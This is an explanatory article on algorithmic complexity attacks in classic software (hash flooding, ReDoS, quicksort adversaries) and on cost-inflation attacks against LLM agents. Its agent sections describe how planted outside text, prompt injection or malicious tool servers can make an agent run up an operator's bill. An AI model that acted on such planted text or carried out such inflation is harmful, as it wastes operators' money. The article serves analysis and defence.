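# Algorithmic complexity attacks and cost-inflation attacks on LLM agents

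## How a tool-using agent runs up a bill

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is such a model run in a loop, where it can call tools, such as a web search or a file editor, and decides when to stop. Organisations that deploy agents often rent the model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pay by the amount of text it takes in and produces. In a cost-inflation attack, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, which makes the agent do far more computation than its job needs, and someone else pays for it. This resembles the algorithmic complexity attack, an older attack on ordinary software in which a small, carefully chosen input forces a program into its slowest behaviour.

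How far the resemblance goes depends on how an agent runs up costs, which a harmless request is enough to show.

### One request, four model calls

Suppose a person asks an agent which of three museums stays open latest on Thursdays. The software around the model, called the host program, opens web pages because the model cannot. The host program first sends the model provider an input made up of its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the person's question. The model outputs a short request to open the first museum's page. As OpenAI describes the procedure, the host program then runs the tool and makes a second request to the model.

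The model has no memory between calls, so in the second request the host program resends the instructions, the tool descriptions, the question and the model's earlier output, with the new page (the tool return) added at the end. Anthropic documents the same behaviour in Claude Code, its coding agent. The third call in the museum run carries two pages and the fourth carries three. The fourth response is an answer with no tool call, so the loop ends.

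A turn is one model call and any tool calls it leads to. In a coding example from Anthropic, the agent takes four turns: it runs some failing tests, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports success. Bigger jobs chain dozens of tool calls, and if nobody sets a limit, the agent keeps running until the model stops by itself.

Some providers can store the history, so that the host program sends only what is new. This saves the programmer trouble, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier input in the chain as input on every call.

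### What the provider charges for

Providers measure text in tokens, and Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. On both companies' main models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Tool names, descriptions and argument formats count as input, as do the results that tools return. Some tools also carry a fee. For example, both companies charge $10 per 1,000 web searches on top of the tokens.

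A one-line answer can be expensive because many models generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company hides these tokens but bills them as output, and a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. In a sample usage record, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were reasoning.

To estimate the cost of the museum run, we assume that the opening input is 3,000 tokens and each museum page is 2,500 tokens, which is Anthropic's estimate for an average web page. Each request to open a page takes 200 output tokens, including reasoning, and the final answer takes 400. For simplicity, we also assume that the host program carries all earlier output forward. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

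| Turn | Newly added input | Total input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tools, question | 3,000 | 200 | 0.80¢ | 0.95¢ |
| 2 | First request and page | 5,700 | 200 | 1.34¢ | 0.91¢ |
| 3 | Second request and page | 8,400 | 200 | 1.88¢ | 0.93¢ |
| 4 | Third request and page | 11,100 | 400 | 2.62¢ | 1.16¢ |
| Whole run | | 28,200 | 1,000 | 6.64¢ | 3.95¢ |

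Without caching, the run costs under seven cents, and input accounts for 85% of that cost. Only 11,100 distinct tokens entered the conversation, but the provider billed 28,200 because the model processed the first museum's page three times and the second page twice. When the host program keeps every tool result, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. At the $8 and $40 per million input and output tokens that OpenAI lists for GPT-6.2 Astra, the same token counts would cost about 27 cents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same two rates for that model.

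In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software-repair problems and found that input tokens drove the cost even with caching on. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code.

Prompt caching, shown in the last column of the table, lowers the price of processing repeated text. The provider saves intermediate results from the model's computation and can reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. On GPT-6.2 Sol, the first pass costs $2.50 per million tokens, which is more than ordinary input, and each later reading costs $0.10, so caching makes the first turn slightly more expensive and the later ones much cheaper. OpenAI gives a longer example for models where a cached reading costs a tenth of the normal rate. Processing the same opening text in ten requests then costs 2.15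 times as much as processing it once at the normal rate, instead of ten times as much.

The discount is easy to lose because the cache matches text from the first token onward, so one change near the beginning makes everything after it count as new input. Anthropic lists some innocent causes, including switching models mid-conversation and, in some configurations, connecting another tool server. Saved text also expires if it goes unused for a while. If the cache failed on the museum run's last turn, the input for that turn would cost 2.8 cents instead of about 0.8.

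The context window limits the total number of tokens in one request, counting input, output and reasoning together. A separate cap limits the length of a single response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a response cap of 128,000, so one full-length response costs $6.40 at $50 per million output tokens. Developers can set a lower cap, but a response that reaches it during hidden reasoning still costs money and returns no visible text. OpenAI also doubles GPT-6 Astra's per-token input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one.

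Neither limit applies to the run as a whole. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, Claude Code replaces the older history with a summary and continues.

### Who can see the meter

The user is the person with the museum question. The operator is whoever deployed the agent and set its limits, and normally receives the invoice, though some people pay a flat subscription instead. A tool supplier runs the service behind a tool, here the museums' web servers. The model provider runs the model. These roles can overlap. For example, a programmer running a coding agent on a laptop is both user and operator.

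The provider can measure the cost most exactly because it meters every call, but it doesn't know what the task is worth and has no obvious way to tell a wasteful run from a long and useful one. It returns token counts with each response, so the host program can keep a running total. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents does this and reports a dollar figure at the end. Its basic usage field covers only the main loop, so someone who reads only that field can miss the usage of subagents, the helpers that an agent can start for parts of a job.

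The operator sees what the host program records and what the provider's dashboard displays, but the user may see nothing until the task ends. Bai and colleagues report two common criticisms of coding agents' pricing: users learn the final cost only when the task finishes, and they pay even if it fails.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who controls the replies of a service that the operator has already connected. This attacker can read incoming requests and adapt later replies to them, but has no direct access to the conversation, the operator's limits or the bill, and so must partly guess whether the attack is working. *Persistent Billable State* does not estimate how often attackers gain this position or address why they would want to, so it is evidence about what such an attacker could do, not about how common the attack is.

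The model has no information about the bill either, unless the host program writes the running cost into its input. It can therefore choose another tool call because it looks useful for the task, without taking the price into account. Zhang and colleagues call this "local cost blindness".

### How outside text gets in

The operator wrote only some of what the model reads. The museum pages came from strangers, as do most documents and search results. Tool descriptions come from tool suppliers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Text also comes from skills, which are packaged instructions that someone installs to teach an agent a particular job. Claude Code adds a skill's instructions to the conversation when the skill is used.

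Where the text enters affects how often the provider bills it. The provider bills a tool's output as input from the next call onward. It can bill a tool's description from the first call, even if the agent never uses the tool, because some configurations load every description from every connected server into every request. Claude Code now defers loading them by default. Anthropic's set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request, more than twice the opening input of the museum run.

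Security researchers have mostly worried about outside text because of prompt injection, in which a model treats such text as an instruction. They usually fear that the agent will leak data or take an unwanted action. Raising the agent's cost is easier. Zhang and colleagues identify three ways to do it: enlarge the history that later calls carry, make the model produce more output, which is expensive, or cause more turns. The second and third will often involve an injected instruction, but the first only requires the outside text to be long.

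Suppose the first museum's page is 25,000 tokens long instead of 2,500, about the size Anthropic gives for a large documentation page. The extra 22,500 tokens go through the model on three calls, which raises the cost of the run without caching from 6.6 cents to 20.1 cents. The agent's answer is the same, because the opening hours haven't changed. The page doesn't have to contain any instructions to the agent, and the museum may simply have a badly built website. A defence that looks for hijacked behaviour would find nothing, since the agent did exactly what the user asked.

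### Denial of service, denial of wallet and amplification

A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable to its intended users, usually by using up something it needs, such as processor time or memory. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's usage bill. Zhang and colleagues trace the formal definition of denial of wallet to work by Kelly and colleagues on serverless computing, a form of cloud hosting in which customers pay for what they use. A hard cap, a limit that stops further work, can determine which kind of attack an inflated agent run counts as. If the operator has set one, the run may hit it before the user gets an answer. Otherwise, the answer may well arrive, and the operator pays for the excess.

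Researchers express the size of such an attack as an amplification factor, the cost under attack divided by some baseline, and the result depends heavily on which baseline they choose. Measured against the normal museum run, the oversized page has a factor of 3.0, or 2.5 if caching works throughout. Zhang and colleagues instead divide all the input tokens in a session by the input tokens of its first call. This gives 31.9 for the oversized page, but it also gives 9.4 for the ordinary run with no attacker, because that run has four turns and the history grows. A large factor of this kind therefore mixes the attacker's contribution with the normal cost of running an agent, and it is a poor guide to the dollar cost if the first call was tiny.

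A few extra cents on a question about museums would not matter, so the first question is whether outside text can push an agent's cost past what its operator budgets for, monitors or bills for. The second is whether the older theory of worst-case inputs explains how that happens.

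## Algorithmic complexity attacks on ordinary software

A program can do very different amounts of work on two inputs of the same length. An algorithm's average-case complexity is the work it does on a typical input of a given size, and its worst-case complexity is the most work it can do on any input of that size. Programmers mostly choose algorithms by their average case because the worst inputs almost never occur by chance, but an attacker who can choose the input can supply one deliberately.

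The textbook example is the hash table, which programs use to store items and find them quickly. A hash function turns each item's name into a number, which determines which of many buckets the item goes into. If the items spread out evenly, each bucket holds about one, and inserting n items takes about n steps. When several items land in the same bucket (a collision), the table keeps them in a list. To check for duplicates, the program must compare each new item in that bucket with every item already on the list.

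If all n items inserted into a hash table collide, each new item must be compared with every item already there, for a total of n(n−1)/2 comparisons. For 10,000 items, that is 49,995,000 comparisons instead of about 10,000 steps, or roughly 5,000 times the work. Doubling the number of items to 20,000 doubles the normal work but quadruples the work in the worst case. Random items would practically never all collide, since the chance that n items fall into the same bucket in a table of b buckets is (1/b)^(n−1).

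### Crosby and Wallach's experiments

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, presented such inputs as a new class of attack that requires three conditions. The hash function must be predictable and known to the attacker, the attacker must be able to choose or predict the items, and enough items must reach the victim for the quadratic running time to matter. The first condition was easy to meet in 2003, when many programs had public source code and used simple, fast hash functions. The attacker could also search for colliding items in advance, on another machine.

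They tried the attack on the programming language Perl, on Squid, which stores copies of web pages to speed up browsing, and on Bro, which watches network traffic for signs of intrusion.

| Program | Input | Time on comparison input | Time on colliding input | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perl 5.6.1 | About 90,000 strings | Under 2 seconds | 6,506 seconds | Over 3,000 times |
| Perl 5.8.0 | About 90,000 strings | Under 2 seconds | 6,838 seconds | Over 3,000 times |
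| Squid | About 143,000 web addresses | 10.55 minutes | 14.57 minutes | 1.4 times |
| Bro | About 64,000 packets | 0.86 minutes | 44.5 minutes | 52 times |

The two versions of Perl tested used different hash functions. As a control, Crosby and Wallach fed each version the strings they had built to collide in the other. Those strings caused no trouble, so they were not inherently slow to process. Preparing both sets took about an hour of processor time, and each set then took its target version almost two hours to process.

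The attack affected Squid much less, adding about 1.7 milliseconds per request. Crosby and Wallach conceded that this was no "smoking gun" and that their test, which used a single machine and canned web pages, was a poor measure of Squid's general performance.

The attack on Bro targeted its port-scan detector, which looks for intruders trying many network ports on a machine to see which ones respond. Bro kept a hash table of which addresses had contacted which ports, and forged packets could fill one of its buckets. Bro normally handled about 1,200 packets per second, but under attack it handled 24. In a live test, a laptop sent attack packets to a Bro server over an otherwise idle network. At 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, the attack made Bro drop 31% of its incoming traffic. Reordering the packets so that Bro had to search more of the bucket's list each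 time raised the loss to 71% at the same bandwidth. At 64 and 160 kilobits per second, Bro dropped 75% and 78%.

These figures come from a 450 MHz machine that ran only the port-scan detector, with a hash table that Crosby and Wallach had already filled with random packets. The server was weak enough that, by their calculation, a flood of random packets at about 400 kilobits per second would also have overloaded it. The attack therefore needed about 25 times less bandwidth than brute force, a large reduction but much smaller than the slowdown in Perl. Losing packets is still serious for an intrusion detector, because the packets it misses could contain another attack.

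### Sorting, pattern matching and decompression

Hash tables are one example, and quicksort, a very common sorting method, is another. Quicksort picks one item as the pivot, moves smaller items to one side and larger ones to the other, and then sorts each side the same way. For a list of n items, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to n log n if the pivots divide the list fairly evenly, but in proportion to n² if nearly everything lands on one side every time. Programmers knew this and tried to choose pivots more carefully.

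*A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) showed that choosing the pivot carefully does not protect quicksort against an opponent who answers the comparisons while the sort is running. McIlroy's program fixes an item's value only when a comparison requires it, and chooses values that make the pivot smaller than almost all the remaining items. It made the standard sorting routines of two operating systems perform about 0.25n² comparisons. For 10,000 items, that is 25 million comparisons, while n log n would be about 130,000.

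Even picking the pivot at random doesn't prevent the attack, because the adversary responds after seeing which pivot the sort has picked. Someone who has to write the whole list in advance can't do that. An algorithm can therefore be safe against a prepared input but unsafe against an opponent who reacts to its choices. The tool supplier in Zhang and colleagues' agent experiments is such an opponent, since it can adapt each reply to the agent's last request.

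Regular expressions are compact patterns that programs use to search or check text, for example to test whether a form field contains a valid date. The standard matching engines in Python, Java, Perl and PHP use backtracking, which means they try one way of fitting the pattern to the text and, if it fails, go back and try another. If two parts of the pattern can match the same characters, the engine may try every way of dividing the text between them. Two overlapping repetitions can make the work grow with the square of the text's length. If every character can match in two ways, each extra character can double the number of attempts, so 30 characters can require about a billion attempts. Attacks that exploit this slowdown are called regular expression denial of service, or ReDoS.

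Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, counted the steps needed to match a simple regular expression consisting of any text, any text again, an equals sign, and any text after it. Matching a three-character text took 23 steps, and matching a 22-character text took 555. When the pattern also required a semicolon, which the text didn't contain, the longer text took 5,353 steps because the engine had to try every possibility before reporting a failure.

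Researchers are still finding new sources of slow matching. Liu, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences*, studied patterns that require the text to repeat something matched earlier, such as the same word twice. Checking for the repeat means comparing a whole stretch of text instead of one character, so these patterns can be slow even without the overlapping repetitions that existing detectors look for. Among 11,385 distinct patterns in the rules of Snort, another intrusion detector, 278 used this feature, and Liu and colleagues found 45 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Their test inputs delayed the evaluation of a rule by 0.6 to 1.2 seconds.

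Another attack uses a decompression bomb, a small file that takes a lot of computing resources to unpack, usually because it expands to an enormous size. It can also take a lot of processor time. *SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues, 2017) produced files of at most 250 bytes that took the compression program bzip2 about 0.2 seconds to unpack, against 0.0006 seconds for other files of that size. Five such files per second, or about 10 kilobits of data, would fully occupy one processor core.

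### Failures in deployed systems

Perl changed its hash function after Crosby and Wallach's warning, but eight years later most web platforms were still open to the same attack. They automatically stored the fields of a submitted web form in a hash table, so a stranger could fill the table by sending a form. *New DOS Attack on PHP, ASP, Java Disclosed at CCC Congress* (Kandek, 2011) reported on a December 2011 talk in Berlin where Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde explained how to carry out the attack with hundreds of thousands of colliding field names. According to InfoQ's *Major Denial of Service Vulnerability Affects Most Web Servers* (2012), one request was enough for the attack, which affected Python, Ruby, PHP, Java and Microsoft's ASP.NET.

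oCERT (2011), which published a joint advisory for the affected projects, blamed predictable collisions together with the lack of a sufficient limit on the number of form fields. Dimandt (2011), in *Efficient Denial of Service Attacks on Web Application Platforms*, passed on an estimate from the talk's slides that one gigabit per second of attack traffic would keep about 10,000 processor cores busy on PHP. Microsoft announced an emergency update for the following day. That is fast for a flaw that researchers had described in 2003, and it suggests that the difficulty had been getting anyone to take the worst case seriously.

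The best-documented regular-expression failures involved no attacker. In July 2016 the programming site Stack Overflow went down for 34 minutes after someone posted a question containing about 20,000 consecutive spaces. According to the site's explanation, quoted in ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016), the failure came from a pattern meant to trim spaces from the ends of lines. The search started at the first space, ran through all the others, failed because the line didn't end there, and began again from the second space. Repeating this for every space took about 200 million checks, the same n(n−1)/2 as in the hash table. The post was on the home page, so every visit repeated the work. The system that distributed visitors among the servers also used the home page to test whether each server was healthy. When the page became slow, the system took the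 servers out of service, which brought down the whole site.

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and filters web traffic for other companies' sites, had a worse failure on 2 July 2019. An engineer deployed a new firewall rule containing a regular expression that backtracked enormously on ordinary traffic. Processors across the network reached nearly 100% use, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. Some staff first suspected a new type of attack, which the team ruled out 18 minutes after the rule went live. According to Graham-Cumming, the outage lasted 27 minutes.

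Several safeguards had failed. Weeks earlier, Cloudflare had mistakenly removed a protection against excessive processor use while trying to reduce the firewall's processor time. Its test suite checked whether the rules blocked the right requests but not how long the rules took to run. The company also sent firewall rules to its entire network within seconds, although it released other software in stages. The Cloudflare outage came from a new pattern processing everyday input, whereas Stack Overflow's came from an unusual input to an existing pattern. Both incidents interrupted service rather than increasing a usage bill.

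Flaws of this kind remain common. Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, collected 490 of them from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. The catalogue gained fewer than 20 such flaws a year before 2020, 103 in 2020, and about 60 a year since. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists one in the publishing platform Ghost, published on 7 October 2026, although only an administrator could trigger it.

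How often anyone exploits these flaws is much less clear. Mahassadi and colleagues checked 286 of them against a list of exploited vulnerabilities from their own earlier research and found 277 (97%) on it. If that is right, ReDoS flaws may be the most exploited kind. But none of the 490 appears in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which the same researchers call the most reliable source. Nor do the entries for these flaws link to either of two well-known collections of attack code. The 97% figure probably deserves little weight until someone reproduces it. Developers often regard these flaws as minor and leave them unfixed, according to *PUFFERDOS* (2026), a paper on generating test inputs for them.

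### Finding slow inputs automatically

Finding a worst-case input by hand requires knowing the algorithm, and specialised tools are not very reliable. Mahassadi and colleagues ran five detectors for slow regular expressions and found that they often disagreed about the same pattern. Petsios and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any program, so they adapted fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes and favour inputs that reach new parts of the code. Their tool, SlowFuzz, instead favours inputs that make the program execute more instructions, and varies them to find even slower ones.

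On simple versions of quicksort and insertion sort, SlowFuzz came within about 16% of the theoretical worst case without any information about how the algorithms worked. Quicksort routines from real operating systems slowed down less, by between 9% and a factor of 3.3. Hash functions were harder to attack, and after about 40 hours on one processor, SlowFuzz had made 20 of 64 items collide in PHP's hash table. Crosby and Wallach had analysed hash functions directly and found around 100,000 colliding strings for each Perl version within about an hour. A search like SlowFuzz's can prove that a slow input exists, but if it finds nothing, a much slower input may still exist.

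*HotFuzz* (Blair, Mambretti and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar search to Java libraries, testing individual routines instead of whole programs. When a routine ran past a time limit, HotFuzz repeated the case in a normal Java installation and kept it only if it was still slow. It flagged 26 flaws in Java's standard runtime and 132 more across 47 of the 100 most popular libraries, and IBM and Oracle confirmed some of them.

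A crash is clearly a fault, but a slow routine may just have a lot of work to do, so Blair and colleagues had a harder time deciding what to count as a flaw than people who look for crashes. They say a program has an algorithmic complexity vulnerability when an adversary can supply inputs that push it past the "desired (or required) bounds" on its time or memory. Someone must have those bounds in mind, even if nobody has written them down. A delay of several milliseconds could be a vulnerability in a fast trading system but irrelevant in a web service that processes requests in the background. The counts of 26 and 132 depend on the time limit that Blair and colleagues chose, and they expected some false positives. The definition matters for LLM agents too, because an operator may never have decided how much a run should cost.

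### Repairs and what they guarantee

For hash tables, Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing. When the program starts, it draws a random secret key, which selects one hash function from a large family. The family is designed so that any two different items an attacker picks collide with a probability of at most some small number ε. Since n items form n(n−1)/2 pairs, the expected number of colliding pairs is at most εn(n−1)/2. With 10,000 items and ε equal to 1 in 10,000, that is at most about 5,000 pairs, compared with about 50 million if all the items collide. The guarantee is an average over possible keys, and it no longer holds if the attacker learns the key. In two small Perl programs, universal hashing changed the running time by no more than about 10% in either direction.

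A secret key doesn't make a weak hash function secure. After the 2011 disclosures, several projects relied on fast hash functions with a random key. oCERT (2012) reported predictable collisions in one such family, MurmurHash, which versions of Ruby and Java used. *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded*, the programme entry for a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's 2012 congress, announced attacks that worked despite the randomisation. The programming guide *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* suggests that passing the input through a simple random key "should be effective", but acknowledges having seen no proof. The 2012 results are a good reason to require such a proof before relying on this method.

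Another approach is to use an algorithm whose worst case is acceptable. This needs no secret, and the guarantee covers inputs nobody has thought of yet. A comment in OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, an implementation of McIlroy's adversary, compares several sorting methods on 4,096 items. Quicksort with random pivots needed 8,388,649 comparisons. Heapsort, whose worst case grows only as n log n, needed 48,233. Introsort, which starts as quicksort and switches to heapsort if the splits are too uneven, needed 151,580. It is popular because it keeps most of quicksort's speed on ordinary lists.

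An equivalent defense for regular expressions has existed since 1968, when Ken Thompson described a method that follows all possible matches at once and reads each character only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. The default engines in Go and Rust work this way, and Cloudflare decided to switch to an engine with this guarantee after its outage. These engines can't handle patterns that refer back to earlier matches, so some existing patterns would need rewriting.

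Input limits keep n small without replacing the slow algorithm. By default, the Apache web server accepts at most 100 header fields per request, which form only 4,950 pairs even if they all collide. That guarantee holds only where the limit is applied. PHP added a configurable limit after 2011, but Petsios and colleagues recount that similar attacks appeared in 2015 through PHP's handling of JSON, a common data format. A limit can also be too loose. Crosby and Wallach cite a report that 400 packets per second could overload a four-processor Linux server despite size limits on the table under attack.

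Limits tight enough to stop an attack may also turn away legitimate users. Atre, Sadok and colleagues (2022), in *SurgeProtector*, give the example of a network device that puts out-of-order packets back in sequence. If the device resets any connection with more than four out-of-order packets, an attacker can't waste much of its time, but it will also cut off legitimate users with bad connections, even when it has plenty of spare capacity.

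A timeout stops any job that runs too long, so the programmer does not have to foresee which inputs will be slow. It limits the time each job takes, but not the total time. A thousand requests that each use up a one-second limit still take a thousand seconds. A timeout also works only if it can interrupt the job. Wikimedia's *Laughing ORES to death with regular expressions and fake threads* describes an outage in a service that rates edits to Wikipedia, where engineers had put timeouts on almost everything and then discovered that these couldn't stop a runaway regular expression. In security software, a check that stops early may also let something harmful through, as Liu and colleagues demonstrated with Snort.

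SurgeProtector changes the order in which a network device processes packets. Atre and colleagues measure an attack by its displacement factor, the amount of innocent traffic it pushes out divided by the amount of traffic the attacker sends. In their simulations, each bit of attack traffic could push about 300 innocent bits out of an intrusion detector. SurgeProtector limits this by ranking packets by processing time divided by size and processing those with the lowest ratio first. Packets with high ratios are still processed when the device has spare capacity, but they are dropped first when it is overloaded. Sharing processing time equally among senders doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can forge addresses and pose as many senders.

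To see why this limits the harm, suppose that innocent packets need one microsecond of processing per 1,000 bits. A 1,000-bit attack packet that needs 50 microseconds goes to the back of the queue, and an overloaded device drops it. To get ahead of the innocent packets, it would have to need no more than one microsecond, and then it could displace at most 1,000 innocent bits. The attacker must therefore send at least one bit for every innocent bit lost, however inefficient the underlying algorithm is. In practice, the worst displacement factor that Atre and colleagues saw was 0.4, and the loss of innocent traffic was 90–99% lower than with the original detector.

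The proof assumes that an attacker cannot make other people's packets take longer to process, so it doesn't cover an attack that fills a shared hash table and slows down everyone's lookups. Preventing that attack still requires a better hash function. The scheduler also has to know how long a packet will take before processing it, and SurgeProtector relies on estimates. Chiang, Atre and Sadok (2022) found in *Robust Heuristics* that sorting jobs into rough size categories is enough to keep the harm within a constant bound. The harm is no longer bounded if the scheduler interrupts jobs that run longer than estimated and puts them back in the queue.

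## What bounds the cost of an agent run

The worst case for an agent run depends on how many tokens the model processes over the whole run, just as the worst case for a hash table depends on the number of comparisons.

### Total input when the host program keeps everything

Suppose an agent makes N model calls. The starting prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, is P tokens long, and each tool return is T tokens long on average. The first call processes P tokens. The second processes P + T, because the host program has added one return, and the third processes P + 2T. The last call processes P + (N − 1)T. Together the calls process P a total of N times and T a total of 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) times. That sum equals N(N − 1)/2, so:

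total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

Zhang and colleagues give this formula for agents that keep every tool return. It leaves out anything else the host program adds to the history, such as the model's own output. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026), an analysis of what coding agents cost, includes that output, in effect counting it as part of T. With the output counted this way, the museum run has P = 3,000, T = 2,700 and N = 4. The formula gives 12,000 + 16,200 = 28,200 tokens, which matches the earlier turn-by-turn total.

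With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, a run of 10 calls uses 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 input tokens. A run of 40 calls uses 80,000 + 780,000 = 860,000, which is about 13 times as many tokens for four times as many calls.

If each of the N calls generates O tokens, the run generates N·O output tokens, and the operator pays the output price for each once. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with 300 output tokens per call and no caching, the 10-call run costs $0.64 in total and the 40-call run costs $7.36.

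### What outside text can change

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways to raise the cost. The table doubles the quantity behind each, one at a time, for the 10-call run.

| Change | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Compared with the original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65,000 | 3,000 | $0.64 | 1.0 times |
| Tool returns twice as long | 110,000 | 3,000 | $1.00 | 1.6 times |
| Responses twice as long | 65,000 | 6,000 | $0.76 | 1.2 times |
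| Twice as many calls | 230,000 | 6,000 | $2.08 | 3.3 times |

Doubling the number of calls raises the cost the most because the model processes the whole preceding history again on every extra call. The cost of a single long return depends on when it arrives. In a run of 10 calls, the model processes a return nine times if it arrives after the first call but only once if it arrives after the ninth.

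Zhang and colleagues checked this in a small test with a document-search tool whose returns they controlled. When they added 400 tokens to the first return only, the next three calls were 404, 407 and 404 tokens longer than in a normal session. When they added 400 tokens to every return, the calls were 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens longer. Each set of figures comes from a single session, but both match what the formula predicts.

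The table assumes that the extra output is hidden reasoning, which the host program doesn't include in later calls. As *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) points out, such reasoning makes a call slower and more expensive without necessarily lengthening later inputs, but any output the host program keeps becomes input for later calls. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token and nothing is cached, processing a kept token as input in five later calls costs as much as generating it.

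Kumar and Pandey examined 600 published runs by coding agents, covering two models and two host programs. The number of calls accounted for 84% of the variation in cost (measured on a logarithmic scale), and the average length of tool returns for 4%. The first figure is high partly by definition, because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its calls. Most returns were also short, with medians between 118 and 286 tokens, although the longest in each group had between 12,854 and 33,494. The 4% therefore describes ordinary work, and an attacker who controls a tool can make its returns longer than that.

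### The ceiling set by limits

Each call has a context window of W tokens and a response cap of M tokens, so a run of n calls can use at most nW input tokens and nM output tokens. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tool servers, uses the output limit to distinguish attacks on a single response, which can produce at most M tokens, from attacks spread over several calls, which can produce up to nM. Its tests set M to 16,384, so 10 calls could produce up to 163,840 tokens.

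The limits on current models are much higher. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of 1 million tokens and a response cap of 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so 40 calls could use up to 40 million input tokens and 5.12 million output tokens. The 40-call run above uses 860,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, or about 2% of the input limit and 0.2% of the output limit.

Input and output share the context window, so the most expensive possible call has 872,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, and costs $12.10 without caching. Forty such calls cost $484, about 66 times as much as the example. A real run would cost less, if only because the first call contains just the starting prompt. Some host programs, including both that Kumar and Pandey studied, also shorten long tool returns. An attacker may be unable to get anywhere near the $484 ceiling.

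Records of real use show a similar gap. According to *TokTier* (2026), a paper on preparing text for agents, a user message typically led to three to five model calls, but the longest 1% led to at least 87 to 103. The median input was 86,000 tokens in OpenAI's Codex and 123,000 in Claude Code. At four calls of 100,000 tokens each, a request uses 400,000 tokens. A limit of 100 calls would cut off only about 1% of requests, but with a million-token window it would allow up to 100 million tokens, 250 times as much.

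The provider sets W and M, but nobody has to limit n. Anthropic's agent toolkit lets an operator limit the number of calls or the spending, but requires neither limit. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for another agent tool, describes optional limits on money, tokens and time, none of which is set by default. Without any limits, n can be any number, so nW is not a ceiling.

The count must also include subagents' calls, because each subagent runs its own loop. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. A job with 1,000 subagents, each limited to 40 calls, can make 40,000 calls. Docker's tool sets one budget for the whole run and counts every agent's usage against it.

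### How caching and compression change the bill

Kumar and Pandey split each call's input into tokens the provider has cached and tokens it has not. The cost of a run is then the sum over all calls of cached input tokens at the cached price, uncached input tokens at the full price, and output tokens at the output price.

Of the 860,000 input tokens in the 40-call run, only 41,000 are new. They consist of the starting prompt and 39 tool returns, since the last call doesn't use a tool, and cost 33 cents at the full rate. The other 819,000 are repeats, which cost 16 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's cached price of $0.20 per million. The table shows the same calculation for runs of different lengths, excluding any surcharge for saving text in the cache.

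| Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | 3,000 | $0.64 | $0.22 |
| 40 | 860,000 | 12,000 | $7.36 | $0.97 |
| 160 | 13,040,000 | 48,000 | $106.24 | $5.78 |

Going from 10 calls to 40 multiplies the cost by 11.5 without caching but by only 4.4 with it, slightly more than the fourfold increase in calls. The total number of input tokens still grows quadratically, but with caching the repeated ones cost a fortieth of the normal price. The total cost of rereading old returns matches that of reading new ones only after about 80 calls, or about 20 on a model where cached text costs a tenth of the normal price.

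For the 600 coding runs, Kumar and Pandey calculated that 98.6% of the input would come from the cache, and that charging everything at the full price would overstate the cost about sevenfold. They simulated a cache that worked almost perfectly, so real savings may be smaller. Still, if an agent uses caching, any estimate of an attack's cost that ignores it is probably much too high.

If the cache never fails and the host program never rewrites the history, at most W input tokens are new over the whole run. The input for 40 calls then costs at most $16 ($8 for new text and $8 for repeats), compared with $320 at the full rate. But the caching discount is easy to lose, so an operator who wants a guaranteed maximum must use $320.

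History compression, also called compaction, reduces the number of tokens rather than their price. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Code, Codex and other popular agents compact in similar ways, usually by having the model summarise the history when it nears the context window limit.

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) shows that if the host program limits each input to B tokens, n calls use at most nB input tokens, so total input grows at most in proportion to the number of calls. Suppose the host program in the 40-call example limits each input to 10,000 tokens. The first nine calls use 54,000 tokens as the history grows to the limit, and the other 31 use at most 310,000. The total is at most 364,000 tokens instead of 860,000, not counting the tokens used to make the summaries. If the host program compresses the history only when the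 input nears a million tokens, this run never reaches that threshold, so compression saves nothing.

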